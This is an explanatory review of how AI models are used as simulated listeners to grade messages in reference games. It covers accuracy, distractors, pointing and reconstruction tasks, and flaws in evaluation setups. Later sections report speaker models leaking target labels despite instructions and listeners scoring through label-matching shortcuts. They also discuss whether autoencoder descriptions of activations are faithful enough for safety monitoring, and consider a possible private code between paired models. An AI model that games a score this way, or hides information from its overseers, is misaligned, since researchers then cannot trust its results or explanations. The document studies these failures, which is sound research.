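# Scoring Models' Messages with a Simulated Listener: Method, Accuracy and Limits of Model-Based Graders

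## What a simulated listener is and what its score is meant to measure

A simulated listener is an AI model that plays the reader in a communication task, so that researchers can score a message by how well the model does the task with it. Most of this work uses reference games, in which one player describes an item from a set and the other must identify it from the description. People used to play both roles. Recruiting them takes time and money, and many researchers now use a multimodal model (one that accepts images as well as text) as the listener.

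### The basic game and its score

In a simple example, four photographs show the same grey cat on the same windowsill. The cat faces left in two of them and right in the other two, and each pair has one photograph with the curtain open and one with it closed. A speaker, who may be a person or a model, learns that the target is the photograph where the cat faces left and the curtain is closed. The other three are distractors. The speaker writes "cat facing left, curtain closed". A listener, who isn't told which photograph is the target, sees the message and all four photographs and chooses one. The message succeeds if the listener chooses the target.

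*Reasoning about Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers* (Andreas and Klein, 2016) describes the same game with two pictures. In its example, the target shows an owl in a tree, and the distractor has no tree. "The owl is wearing a hat" is true of the target, but a human listener is likely to choose correctly only if the sentence mentions the tree. "A grey cat on a windowsill" has the same fault in the game above. A message has to distinguish the target from the distractors shown with it, so the same sentence can work in one set and fail in another.

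For *N* messages, with *tᵢ* as the target of message *i* and *cᵢ* as the listener's choice, the score is

*A* = (1/*N*) Σ 1[*cᵢ* = *tᵢ*],

where 1[*cᵢ* = *tᵢ*] equals 1 if the choice matches the target and 0 otherwise. This average is the listener accuracy. A listener that finds the target for 150 messages out of 200 has an accuracy of 75%.

That figure means little without the chance level, which is the accuracy of a listener that guesses at random: 25% with four pictures, 33% with three and 50% with two. An accuracy of 75% is two thirds of the way from chance to perfect accuracy with four pictures, but only half of the way with two. Accuracy can also fall below chance, because a message that describes a distractor will push a competent listener's accuracy towards 0%.

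### Why a task replaced reference texts

The older way to grade machine-written text is to compare it with texts that people have written for the same input. BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR and CIDEr, the best-known measures of this type, give higher scores to text that shares more words and short word sequences with these references. This method works badly for pictures, because one picture allows so many good descriptions. Mao, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *Generation and Comprehension of Unambiguous Object Descriptions*, called general image captioning "subjective and ill-posed" for this reason and turned to the narrower problem of describing one object in a photograph so that the description fits nothing else there. Success on this problem can be judged by whether a listener can identify the object from the description.

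They applied the standard to both their dataset and their generating model. For the dataset, they chose objects that appeared in a photograph with at least one other object of the same type. One crowdworker described the object, and another read the description and tried to click on the object. The researchers kept the description if the click landed inside the object's outline, and otherwise asked a new worker to write another. They collected 104,560 descriptions this way. To test the generating model, they gave its descriptions to their own comprehension model and checked whether that model identified the original object. They considered this test much more reliable than the usual captioning measures.

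In *Communication-based Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, Newman, Cohn-Gordon and Potts (2019) extended the argument to generated text in general. They observed that overlap measures penalize good synonyms and can reward a sentence even when a single "not" has reversed its meaning. Human ratings avoid this problem, but they are expensive, and rating sentences is unlike anything people ordinarily do with them. They proposed comparing what the speaker has in mind with what the listener believes after reading, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. In a reference game the speaker is certain of the target, so the divergence for a message *u* reduces to −log *L*(target | *u*), where *L* is the listener's probability. Undoing the logarithm gives a simple score, the probability that the listener assigns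 to the target. For a person who clicks on one picture, this probability is 1 or 0, and its average over messages is the accuracy defined above.

They tried this on a game with three colour patches, one of which was the target. Crowdworkers wrote descriptive messages that fitted only the target, ambiguous messages that fitted the target and another colour, and misleading messages that fitted only a wrong colour. Most of the misleading messages were good descriptions of a different target in the same set. A sound measure should score descriptive messages highest and misleading ones lowest. The researchers trained two small networks as listeners for this game. The "literal" listener maps words to a region of colour space, and the "pragmatic" listener picks the colour that would most probably have led a speaker to write those words. On the human-written messages in the test set, the literal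 listener found the target 76.5% of the time and the pragmatic listener 75.0%, against a chance level of 33%.

| Scorer | Correlation with message quality |
|---|---|
| Human listeners | 0.701 |
| Literal listener (trained model) | 0.581 |
| Pragmatic listener (trained model) | 0.554 |
| METEOR | 0.482 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.441 |
| CIDEr | 0.401 |
| BLEU-1 | 0.363 |

The human figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers kept a descriptive message only if at least two of three human listeners found the target with it. The comparison between trained listeners and overlap measures is more informative. Newman and colleagues wrote that their method "dramatically" outperformed overlap measures, which seems fair for BLEU but overstated for METEOR.

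They acknowledged the method's assumptions. It counts every failure against the speaker, although a listener that picks the wrong target for a quarter of people's own messages must sometimes fail on a good one. It also ignores anything in a message that does not affect the listener's choice, so "blue dark on click the" gets the same score as "click on the dark blue" if both lead to the same patch.

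The listeners have changed since then. Andreas and Klein used a trained listener inside their speaker to choose among draft descriptions, but they tested the final descriptions on people, who chose the right picture 81% of the time, compared with 69% for an earlier method. Mao and colleagues and Newman and colleagues also used purpose-trained models for scoring. Later studies used general multimodal models. *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Pragmatically Competent Listeners* (2025) tested them as listeners on colour games that people had played with each other, and *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) had GPT-5 play with people and with a copy of itself. In *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, Wright and Suhr (2026) scored machine-written descriptions of objects in photographs with both human listeners and the general multimodal model Qwen2.5-VL.

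### Three things the score could estimate

An accuracy of 75% describes how one listener performed on one batch of messages. Researchers usually want it to show that people would understand the messages, that the listener model can use them, or that the messages contain the needed information at all. One of these can easily be true when another is false.

People given the earlier message, "cat facing left, curtain closed", will find the target, but a listener model that confuses left and right will choose the photograph with the cat facing right and the curtain closed. The message scores 0 even though it contains the information and is clear to people. If a speaker model has the same confusion, it will write those five words when the target shows the cat facing right. People will then choose the wrong photograph, while a listener built on the same model will share the confusion and choose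 the target. This message also contains the information, for any reader who knows to swap "left" and "right".

Mao and colleagues encountered this possibility in their own results. On their test set, with the true object boxes as the candidates, their comprehension model found the object for 81.1% of the machine-written descriptions but only 60.6% of the human-written ones. They offered two possible explanations. The machine's descriptions were shorter, and the generating and comprehending models shared parameters, so the comprehension model could still find a dog that was described as a "cat". When crowdworkers compared machine and human descriptions for 1,000 of the test objects, they judged 20.4% of the machine's to be as good as the human one or better. The percentages measure different things, because the crowdworkers stated a preference and did not try to find the objects. Still, it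 is hard to treat the 81.1% as an estimate of what people understand.

A simulated listener meant to predict human success must also have the same information as the intended readers. In *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery*, Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues (2026) gave written requests for help with a robot to two groups of human listeners. One group saw reference information, such as labels on the robot's parts, and succeeded in 76.2% of trials. The other group did the same tasks without it and succeeded in 47.9%. Some parts had invented names such as "Vornak", and a request that relies on the name alone is useless to a helper who can't see the labels. Even people shouldn't be expected to succeed every time. In Wright and Suhr's test, human listeners found the target for 92.5% of the descriptions that other people had written.

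Some researchers do want to know what a model can use. In *CaptionQA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a text-only language model answer multiple-choice questions about an image from its caption alone. They chose a model as the reader because captions in search engines, shopping sites and robots often go straight into another model. For that purpose, the model's success is the right thing to measure. But the score depends on the reader as well as the caption, so Yang and colleagues compared four candidate readers before choosing one.

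The question of whether the information is there at all has a mathematical form. Four equally likely targets call for log₂ 4 = 2 bits. "Cat facing left" supplies one bit, and even an ideal listener with only that message will be right half the time. Shannon's information theory, which defines these bits, assumes a reader with unlimited computing power, for whom an encrypted message is as informative as the plain text. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, restrict the reader to a family *V* of prediction methods and define the information that a message *X* gives about a target *Y* as

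*I_V*(*X* → *Y*) = *H_V*(*Y* | ∅) − *H_V*(*Y* | *X*).

*H_V*(*Y* | *X*) is the smallest average error that any method in *V* can reach with the message, where error is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true target. *H_V*(*Y* | ∅) is the same quantity without the message. If *V* contains every possible function, the difference between the two is Shannon's measure. If *V* contains only methods for reading ordinary language, encrypting the message brings the difference close to zero, because the information "still exists but becomes unusable" (*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, 2021).

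If a simulated listener's accuracy is well above chance, the messages carry information about the targets, provided that nothing else, such as the target's position on the screen, reveals the answer. The messages may still carry information when accuracy is at chance, since that result shows only that this listener could not use them.

### Listeners and rating judges

Researchers also use models as rating judges, which grade text directly. In a typical example, from *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), the model receives an image and a caption, analyses how well they match, and then gives a whole-number score from 1 to 5. The task itself does not determine whether a 4 is correct. Researchers can compare the model's scores with people's average ratings, as that paper does, but both are sets of opinions.

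A simulated listener gives an answer, and the researchers know in advance which answer is right. Yang and colleagues similarly count whether their reader succeeds at a task using the caption, regardless of how the caption looks to a model. Ekpo and colleagues applied the same standard to people, judging success by the final state of the task (the right parts connected, the right object retrieved) rather than by the helper's own report.

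The two kinds of grader can disagree sharply about the same sentence. A judge that sees only the target photograph could fairly give "a grey cat on a windowsill" full marks for accuracy, while a listener that sees all four photographs can only guess which one is meant. A judge can also grade grammar, tone or politeness, for which a reference game has no target, but its grades may shift with irrelevant features such as a text's length or the order in which texts are presented.

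### Reliability and validity

A known target shows whether a choice was right, but not what a high score means. Social scientists have long used the terms "reliable" and "valid" to address that question. An instrument is reliable if repeating the measurement gives the same reading, and valid if the reading tracks what it is supposed to measure. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) likens reliability to precision in statistics and validity to freedom from bias.

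Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, illustrate the difference between consistency and usefulness with a thermometer stuck at one reading, which is perfectly consistent but can't measure the temperature. They tested seven judge models on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. At settings where the judges kept the same verdict after 94.5% of harmless rewordings, they changed it after only 31.9% of edits that altered the correct verdict.

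Their subjects were judges, but both tests also apply to listeners. A listener's choice of photograph should stay the same if "facing left" becomes "looking left", but change if "left" becomes "right". Repeating a run checks much less. The reader that Yang and colleagues selected varied by only 0.02% in accuracy between runs, which shows excellent reliability but provides no evidence about human readers.

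Validity also depends on the claim. The same 75% may be a valid measure of what one model can use but a poor measure of what people would understand. A claim about people needs human answers to the same messages, and even good agreement with those answers would not fully establish validity. In *LLJ Cards*, a guide to using language models as judges, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) point out that correlation with a chosen reference captures only one aspect of validity, and that the consequences of using the scores are another.

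Wright and Suhr's results show how this could happen. They combined success and brevity into a single measure of distance from human-written descriptions, where lower is better. Their original speaker scored 1.41. One retrained speaker, which had learned to write descriptions of about two words, improved to 0.99 with Qwen2.5-VL as the listener. With human listeners it scored 1.49, worse than before the training. A developer who had only the score from the model listener would have chosen the retrained speaker over the original.

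## Choosing what the listener must do: pick, point, reconstruct or answer questions

A simulated listener can pick an item from a set, point to an object in a scene, reconstruct the target from the message, or answer questions about it. A message that gets a perfect score on one of these tasks can fail another, so the task has to match the claim researchers want to make.

### Picking from a set

In picking, the basic reference game, the listener chooses the target from *K* candidates. The score is the listener's accuracy, and chance is 1/*K*. High accuracy shows that this listener could use the messages to tell the targets from the distractors in their sets, but not that the messages were true. For example, "Dog facing left, curtain closed" will probably succeed with the four photographs of the grey cat, because none of them shows a dog and only the target fits the rest of the message.

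The distractors determine which details a message must include. "A grey cat on a windowsill" leaves the listener guessing among the four photographs of the cat, so accuracy is 25%. If the distractors are instead a bicycle, a bowl of soup and a lighthouse, the same message is enough for any competent listener, and accuracy rises to 100%. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, gives the general rule that random distractors require only coarse messages, but if the distractors differ from the target in one detail, the message must include that detail.

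Researchers who want a demanding test therefore look for similar distractors. *Can Frontier LLMs Match Natively Multimodal Embeddings?* (2026) starts with a pool of 5,000 captioned images and uses a text encoder to measure how similar the captions are to one another. Each target is grouped with the 24 images whose captions are most similar to its own, so a random guess is right 4% of the time. The encoder was not one of the systems under test, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so no system helped choose its own distractors. The researchers compared captions rather than pixels because they wanted images that are hard to tell apart given a caption.

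Another option is to use several levels of difficulty. *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses records of 197 games between people, each with 60 rounds. The candidates in each round are three grids, each with nine coloured squares. The distractors' colours are far from the target's in the easiest of three conditions and close to them in the hardest. Accuracy at each level is more informative than one average, which depends on how many easy rounds the set contains.

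Distractors can also be too similar to the target. Automatic searches sometimes return a near-copy, and no honest description can separate two pictures that look the same. *Factorized MLLM Embeddings for Composed Image Retrieval* (2026), which concerns training data for image search, discards pairs whose visual similarity exceeds 0.99 out of a maximum of 1. The filter removed 743 of 58,219 pairs from one dataset and 277 of 56,776 from another. In a reference game, an undetected pair of this kind would limit even a perfect listener to 50% accuracy.

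What the speaker can see also matters. A speaker that sees only the target can't know which details distinguish it from the other items, so a failure on a hard set may not be the speaker's fault. In the basket game of *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (2026), the speaker sees twelve baskets and is prompted to list those that resemble the target and to plan which features set the target apart. The listener's pool also contains baskets that the speaker never sees. A length limit matters too, because a speaker without one can list everything in the picture and leave the listener to work out which details matter. The prompts in *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) set a maximum number of words.

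### Pointing to a place in a picture

In a pointing task, the listener sees one whole picture and marks the object that the message describes. In ReferItGame (2014), an earlier version played by people, one player described an object in a photograph and another clicked on it. The game produced 130,525 descriptions of 96,654 objects, according to the survey *Referring Expression Comprehension* (2020).

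There are two usual scoring rules, and both start from a rectangle, or bounding box, drawn around the target. If the listener gives a point (*x*, *y*), it scores a hit when the point lies inside the box. Wright and Suhr, who used this rule for speakers trained on estimates of human gaze, write it as

*bₓ* ≤ *x* ≤ *bₓ* + *b_w* and *b_y* ≤ *y* ≤ *b_y* + *b_h*,

where (*bₓ*, *b_y*) is the box's top left corner and *b_w* and *b_h* are its width and height. If the listener draws a box of its own, the score depends on intersection over union:

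IoU = (area that the two boxes share) / (total area that they cover).

The listener succeeds if this ratio is above 0.5. Two boxes of equal size must share two thirds of their area to reach that threshold.

The rules can score the same answer differently. Suppose the target's box is 100 pixels square, and the listener draws a box of the same size 40 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 6,000 square pixels and together cover 14,000, so the IoU is 0.43 and the listener fails. But the centre of its box is inside the target's, so a listener that gave that point would succeed. The point rule can also accept a click on the wrong object. If the target is a woman with a cat on her lap, a click on the cat falls inside the woman's box. The overlap rule would reject a box around the cat because it is far too small, and a test against the woman's exact outline, like the one Mao and colleagues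 used for their crowdworkers' clicks, would reject the click.

When the listener must point to an object in a picture, a high score shows that the message led it to the right place. The other objects in the picture serve as distractors, so researchers don't have to choose them, but they also can't control how hard the task is. Some ReferItGame photographs contain only one object of the target's type, so "boat" may be enough to identify it. A message such as "bottom left corner" can also succeed without describing the object. A low score may mean that the message failed to identify the target, or that the listener understood it but placed its box badly.

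The chance level is also harder to determine than in a picking task. A random click hits the target with a probability equal to the box's share of the picture, which ranged from 1% to 30% for the objects Wright and Suhr used to train their speakers. But *CLEVR-Ref+* (2019) warns that on the usual datasets, a listener can ignore the message and still do much better than random guessing by choosing the most prominent object in the foreground. Newer test sets make such guessing harder by choosing targets that one detail sets apart. In *GroundingME* (2025), one target is a boat with "1-1-03" on its hull, and another is a tree with a few brown leaves on some of its upper branches.

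### Rebuilding the target

A listener can also work without candidates. It reads the message and produces its own version of the target, and the score is the similarity between that version and the target.

Hakimov, D'Agostini and colleagues (2026), in *The Image Reconstruction Game*, had models play this game over several turns. A describer model sees the target image and writes instructions for an image generator, which never sees the target. The describer then compares the generator's picture with the target and writes a correction. The game ends when the describer declares the picture satisfactory or after ten turns. Each message can contain at most 200 tokens (words or pieces of words). The 140 targets, half easy and half hard, fall into seven categories: simple shapes, geometry diagrams, function graphs, line graphs, bar graphs, pie charts and photographs. The researchers paired two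 describers, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL-30B, with two generators, Gemini 3.1 (Nano Banana) and GPT-Image-1.5.

Similarity between pictures has no agreed formula, so this listener task needs a judge. Human annotators rated how closely each picture matched its target on a scale from 0 to 10. They also chose whether the first or final picture from each game was closer to the target. Three models did both tasks, and LipSim, a network built to measure visual similarity, did only the second. The human ratings cover one pairing, GPT-5.2 with GPT-Image-1.5, and the annotators were all co-authors on the paper.

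| Automatic measure | Correlation with human ratings | Same choice as people | Cohen's κ for choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.56 | 60.9% | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.51 | 54.9% | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.41 | 48.9% | −0.01 |
| LipSim | – | 54.9% | 0.06 |

Cohen's κ is 0 when two judges agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. By this measure, even GPT-5.2 tracked people's choices poorly, and Qwen3-VL-30B did not track them at all. People did not agree closely with each other either (an average correlation of 0.48 for ratings, and a κ of 0.29 for choices), so the low agreement is partly due to the question itself. But that does not explain why all three models gave higher ratings than people did. Hakimov and colleagues conclude that the automatic scores need to be recalibrated against human ones before anyone uses them to set a quality threshold.

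They call the describer the dominant factor in reconstruction quality, but the average ratings from GPT-5.2, the judge whose ratings were closest to people's, make the generator look nearly as important. With Gemini as the generator, changing the describer from Qwen3-VL-30B to GPT-5.2 raised the average from 7.02 to 8.09. With GPT-Image-1.5 as the generator, the same change raised it only from 6.69 to 7.09. With GPT-5.2 as the describer, Gemini therefore scored a full point higher than GPT-Image-1.5. A low reconstruction score may mean that the listener draws badly.

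Improvement over turns can also mislead. When the researchers cut the describer's limit to 10 tokens, the final picture was rated above the first in 64% of games, compared with 18% at 200 tokens. The longer messages still produced better final pictures. Those pictures improved less often because there was less to correct after the first turn.

### Putting a model's activations into words

Reconstruction needs no judge if the target is a list of numbers, because a computer can directly measure the distance between the original and the reconstruction. Activations, the numbers a language model computes as it processes text, are one such target. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a pair of models at Anthropic to translate activations into English and back. The speaker, called the verbalizer,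 describes an activation in a few short paragraphs. The listener, called the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Both begin as copies of the model under study.

If *h* is an activation, *ĥ* its reconstruction and *h̄* the average activation, the score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²,

where E denotes an average over many activations. A listener that ignores the message and always returns the average activation scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. The pairs reached 0.3 to 0.4 after a preliminary stage of training on text summaries, and 0.6 to 0.8 after training together.

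The descriptions do carry information relevant to the model's behaviour. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyming couplet with "rabbit", and the description of its activation mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the description to one about a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's activation. The model changed its rhyme accordingly about half the time.

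The score does not require a description to be readable or true. Preliminary training on summaries and a penalty for drifting from that style keep the text in ordinary English, but false details still appear. For example, given a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, removing a true claim usually hurt the reconstruction more than removing a false one. But the pattern was noisy, so the reconstructor is only a weak check on any single claim.

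### Identification and discrimination

In October 2026, two papers argued that this weakness is inherent in reconstruction tests. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that a successful reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to recover the activation. Similarly, a library's shelf mark identifies exactly one book without describing its contents.

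Denamganaï turned the point into an experiment by defining two kinds of game. In a *generative* game, the listener *L* builds a copy of the target *s* from the message *z*, and the players try to minimise

E[dist(*s*, *L*(*z*))].

No other item appears in this formula, so nothing rewards a message for ruling one out. In a *discriminative* game, the listener gives every candidate a score for how well it fits the message, and succeeds only if

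*L*(*s*₀, *z*) > *L*(*sₖ*, *z*) for every distractor *sₖ*,

where *s*₀ is the target. Natural language autoencoders train on a generative game. A safety researcher who reads their output is playing a discriminative one, because the researcher has to tell a true account of the activation from plausible false accounts.

Denamganaï tested a publicly released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B on 40 chat conversations. The reconstructor turned each candidate account into an activation, and the account whose activation lay at the smallest angle to the real one won. This setup favours the autoencoder, since a human reader never sees the real activation. The verbalizer's description served as the true account. It won all 320 comparisons against descriptions of other conversations, a result Denamganaï calls "identification".

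A separate model then wrote rival accounts by changing a claim in the true one. For one conversation about trademark compliance, the rival replaced "trademark" with "copyright" and kept every other word. Against rivals with one false claim, the true account won only 60.2% of comparisons, where chance is 50%. Like "a grey cat on a windowsill", the description of the trademark conversation works well against random distractors but is nearly useless against close ones.

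Substituting another conversation's description increased the reconstruction's error by an average of 23.86 degrees, while making just one claim false increased it by 0.06 degrees. Light rewording that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees, so the reconstruction was more sensitive to a change in wording than to a false claim. Denamganaï also considered whether the two models had developed a private code that outsiders' edits would break. That seems unlikely, because rewriting by an outside model typically moved the reconstruction by only 2.1% of the distance to another conversation's description.

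The 60.2% figure is uncertain because it comes from one autoencoder and 35 conversations, with a 95% interval of 47.1% to 72.8%. The experiment also assumes that the verbalizer's description is true, but verbalizers are known to invent details, and a false description would pull the result towards chance. The angle may also be a poor way to read the reconstructor's output. A small trained probe told original descriptions from reworded ones 90.3% of the time, compared with 53.3% for the angle, but Denamganaï had not yet tried the probe on the rivals.

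Other results support the broader argument. Denamganaï cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner in which one autoencoder began training with implausible descriptions. It ended with an FVE of 0.68, almost equal to the 0.70 of a normal one. But a model judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal autoencoder. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, followed training over 500 steps. After the first 100, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less useful for working out when a book was written or how a model had solved a mathematics problem.

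Reconstruction measures how much of the target a message covers overall, so it gives little weight to a small detail, even if that detail is the one that matters. Denamganaï recommends testing descriptions against equally specific rivals, which amounts to adding a picking task with hard distractors.

### Answering questions from the message

Another way to keep a grader from missing a small detail is to ask about it directly. *AlphaGRPO* (2026), a paper on rewards for image generators, gives an example in which the prompt called for a tree that partly hides a bench, and one of two generated pictures got this wrong. Qwen3-VL-30B gave both pictures 0.848 when asked for an overall quality score. The paper instead asks the model whether the tree partly hides the bench.

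To test a message with questions, we hide the original from the listener, give it the message and a question, and compare its answer with the known one. Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025) built a summarization game this way in *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*. The speaker summarizes a passage, and the listener, a model already trained to answer questions, must answer a question about the passage from the summary alone. The passages, questions and correct answers come from existing reading-comprehension datasets.

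The researchers first checked whether the listener's success depended on the quality of the text. The listener did best when given the correct answer, next best with the full passage and worst with no text. Its performance fell steadily as they deleted more of the passage or scrambled more of its words. Removing only function words such as "the" and "of" made little difference, an early sign that text with bad grammar could still score well.

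The game has an obvious winning strategy, which is to copy out the whole passage. Stöpler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for length:

score = (1 − *λ*) · ROUGE-L(answer, correct answer) − *λ* · (summary length / passage length),

where *λ*, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the penalty. In another version, the penalty depended on surprisal, a measure of how improbable the listener model finds the text. They then trained a small speaker model on these scores. Without a penalty, its summaries grew from about half the length of the passage to more than 70%. With a strong length penalty, they became telegraphic and lost their function words, an effect that was much weaker with the surprisal penalty. The speaker's grammar didn't improve under any setting. A listener that can extract the answer from a telegram gives the speaker no reason to write sentences.

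Scoring answers with ROUGE-L, which measures the words two texts share in the same order, brings back a weakness of the older reference-based scores. If the correct answer is "in 1912", a listener that answers "1912" scores 0.67, and one that answers "in 1921" still scores 0.5. Multiple-choice questions, like those Yang and colleagues used for image captions, avoid this problem, but a listener can guess correctly by chance, and someone has to write plausible wrong options.

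If the listener could not have answered the questions without the message, a high score shows that the message supplied the answers in a form the listener could use. The questions determine which details the message must get right, as distractors do in picking. If no question covers which way the cat is facing, a summary can omit that detail or get it wrong without lowering its score.

### Which task to use

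| Task | Suits | A high score shows | Left untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | Cases where researchers can supply distractors that differ in the details of interest | The message separates the target from those distractors | Details that all the candidates share, and false claims that don't change the choice |
| Point | Objects in real scenes | The message leads to the right place in the picture | Properties not needed to find the object |
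| Reconstruct | Targets with no natural set of alternatives | The message covers most of the target | Small details and the truth of single claims |
| Answer questions | Messages whose readers have known needs | The message supplies the answers to those questions | Anything that no question covers |

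## Running the game so that the listener must use both message and image

Even with well-chosen distractors, the listener may be able to find the target without reading the message or without looking at the pictures, in which case we can learn little about the message from its accuracy. Whether this is possible depends on details of the set-up that often appear only in a paper's appendix.

Hua and Artzi (2024) built ICCA (In-context Conversational Adaptation) in *Talk Less, Interact Better* to test whether multimodal models adapt to a partner during a conversation. It is a useful example because they tried several set-ups on the same games. ICCA is a repeated reference game, in which the same items return over several rounds so that partners can settle on shared names. It uses records of 54 games between people, each with four similar photographs and six repetitions. Every photograph is the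 target once per repetition, so each game has 24 trials. To test a model as the listener, the researchers replay the human speaker's messages to it. In one game, these shrink from "dirty truck going towards the bridge" to "dirty truck". The models date from 2023 and early 2024, so their accuracies are not evidence of how today's models perform, but the problems with the set-ups can affect any listener.

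### Labels and their order

A model usually answers in text instead of clicking on a picture as a person can, so each picture needs a label, which should not be a word that speakers might use. *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Pragmatically Competent Listeners* used "left", "middle" and "right" for three grids of coloured squares. One speaker described a square inside the left-hand grid with "the right bottom is a bright purplish blue", and all eight models in that example chose the right-hand grid. When "middle" was the only position word in a dialogue, LLaVA 34B answered "middle" 99.5% of the time, although only about a third of the targets were in the middle. Even Qwen2-VL 72B, the most accurate model in the study, answered "middle" 69.0% of the time.

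Some of these models also favoured "left", the label that came first in the prompt. With four pictures, a listener that always answers "A" scores 25% if the targets are spread evenly over the labels, but 40% if "A" is correct in 40% of trials. Researchers can prevent this by shuffling the pictures before each trial and making each label correct equally often. The speaker and the listener should also see the pictures in different orders, as people do in these games, so that "the first one" is useless as a message.

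Pictures in the prompt's examples need different labels from those in the real game. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) gave their speaker model a demonstration game before the real one. They labelled the pictures M to P in the demonstration and A to D in the real game so that the model would not confuse the two sets.

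### Leaked labels

A speaker that knows the target's label could write "Image B" and get a perfect score without describing the image. ICCA prompts the speaker not to mention labels, but models do not always follow this instruction.

Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, when they adapted a human game for pairs of models. The items were 20 tangrams, abstract figures with no standard names. Each had a random two-letter tag, which the listener gave instead of clicking. The researchers tried three models before the main study. Llama-3.2-Vision scored only 18.75% on a test of reading the tags, too low for its choices in the game to be meaningful. GPT-4o scored 90.0% but often leaked the target's tag in difficult rounds. The team ran three sessions of GPT-5 at each of 12 combinations of reasoning effort and verbosity, and chose high effort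 with medium verbosity, which gave 94% accuracy and no leaked tags.

The main study went less smoothly. A program ended each session as soon as the speaker leaked a tag, which eventually happened in all 45 sessions. With 905 rounds in total, there was about one leak every 20 rounds. Three sessions were too few to show that leaks were rare, and choosing the best of 12 settings tends to make the winner look better than it is. A wrong guess only prolonged a round, so the 45 unsuccessful rounds appear to be the 45 leaks. If so, the reported success rate of 95% mostly measures how often the speaker avoided leaking.

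Before the listener sees a message, a program can search it for the target's label and count it as a failure if the label appears. The labels must not be ordinary words, because the program would wrongly flag any message that used a label such as "at" in its ordinary sense. A safer design gives the speaker no labels and marks the target with a frame. Wang and colleagues used a frame, but they also kept the labels identical in both players' views, so the listener could use any label that leaked.

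In a game without pictures, an item's name can give it away in the same way. In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) used the names of everyday objects as items and GPT-4o-mini as the listener. They barred speakers from using any part of the target's name, so a speaker could not call a dustpan "the pan".

### How often the listener sees the pictures

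In ICCA's standard version, the researchers reshuffle the four photographs and show them again at every trial. The prompt keeps all the earlier trials, so it contains 96 pictures by the end. The researchers also tested simpler versions.

| Version | Pictures | Labels | Earlier trials | GPT-4, first repetition | GPT-4, sixth repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Shown at every trial | Reshuffled | Kept | 88.9% | 91.2% |
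| No history | Shown with each separate trial | No earlier labels to match | Removed | 87.5% | 83.8% |
| Images once | Shown only at the start | Fixed | Kept | – | 100% |

People reached 99.5% accuracy, or one error in the 216 trials that make up each repetition across the 54 games. GPT-4 therefore looks as good as a person when it is shown the pictures once, but clearly worse when they are reshuffled.

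The standard version is difficult partly because of the number of pictures. Only two of the five models, GPT-4 and the open model IDEFICS, could accept enough of them. IDEFICS started at 46.8% and fell to chance. When Hua and Artzi asked it to describe a picture by its label, it did so correctly with up to four pictures but often described the wrong one when there were more. Its low score therefore at least partly reflected a weakness in the listener, and the same test is worth running on any new listener before the game.

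However, fixed labels, rather than fewer pictures, made the game easier for GPT-4. In another version, the photographs appeared at every trial but always in the same order, so each kept its label. GPT-4 did about as well as when it saw them once, and better than when they were reshuffled.

### The label-matching shortcut

When the labels never change, the listener can answer without looking at the pictures. Suppose the history shows that "dirty truck going to bridge" meant Image B. When "dirty truck" arrives, the listener can find the most similar earlier message and repeat its label. Reshuffling the pictures means the listener has to find the truck again to know its new label, though remembering the earlier message still helps.

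Hua and Artzi tested this shortcut in three ways:

- **Black pictures.** They replaced every photograph with a black rectangle and kept the labels fixed. The models started at around chance or below it, then improved as the game went on. They could only have done this by matching messages to labels.
- **Wrong pictures from the start.** They showed the photographs under the wrong labels but did not change the answer key. A listener might see the truck as Image C and then learn that the answer was B. Accuracy again started low and rose.
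- **Wrong pictures at the end.** They ran five normal repetitions, then showed the photographs in a new order during the sixth without changing the answer key. A listener that matched labels would still score close to 100%. One that followed the pictures would score about 25%, because a photograph has a one in four chance of returning to its old label.

In the last test, GPT-4 fell from 99.5% to 27.3% and Claude 3 Opus from 98.6% to 22.2%. IDEFICS fell only from 87.5% to 69.4%, so it must have relied much more on the text. Hua and Artzi conclude that GPT-4 and Claude did not depend too heavily on the shortcut.

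That conclusion holds for a listener shown new pictures. In the ordinary images-once game, no new pictures appear, and looking at the pictures and matching labels lead to the same answer, so GPT-4's 100% could have come from either. Hua and Artzi state more broadly in a poster that models "exploit shortcuts to show convention formation without visual grounding". The tests with black pictures show that models can do this, but not how often they do it when the real pictures are available.

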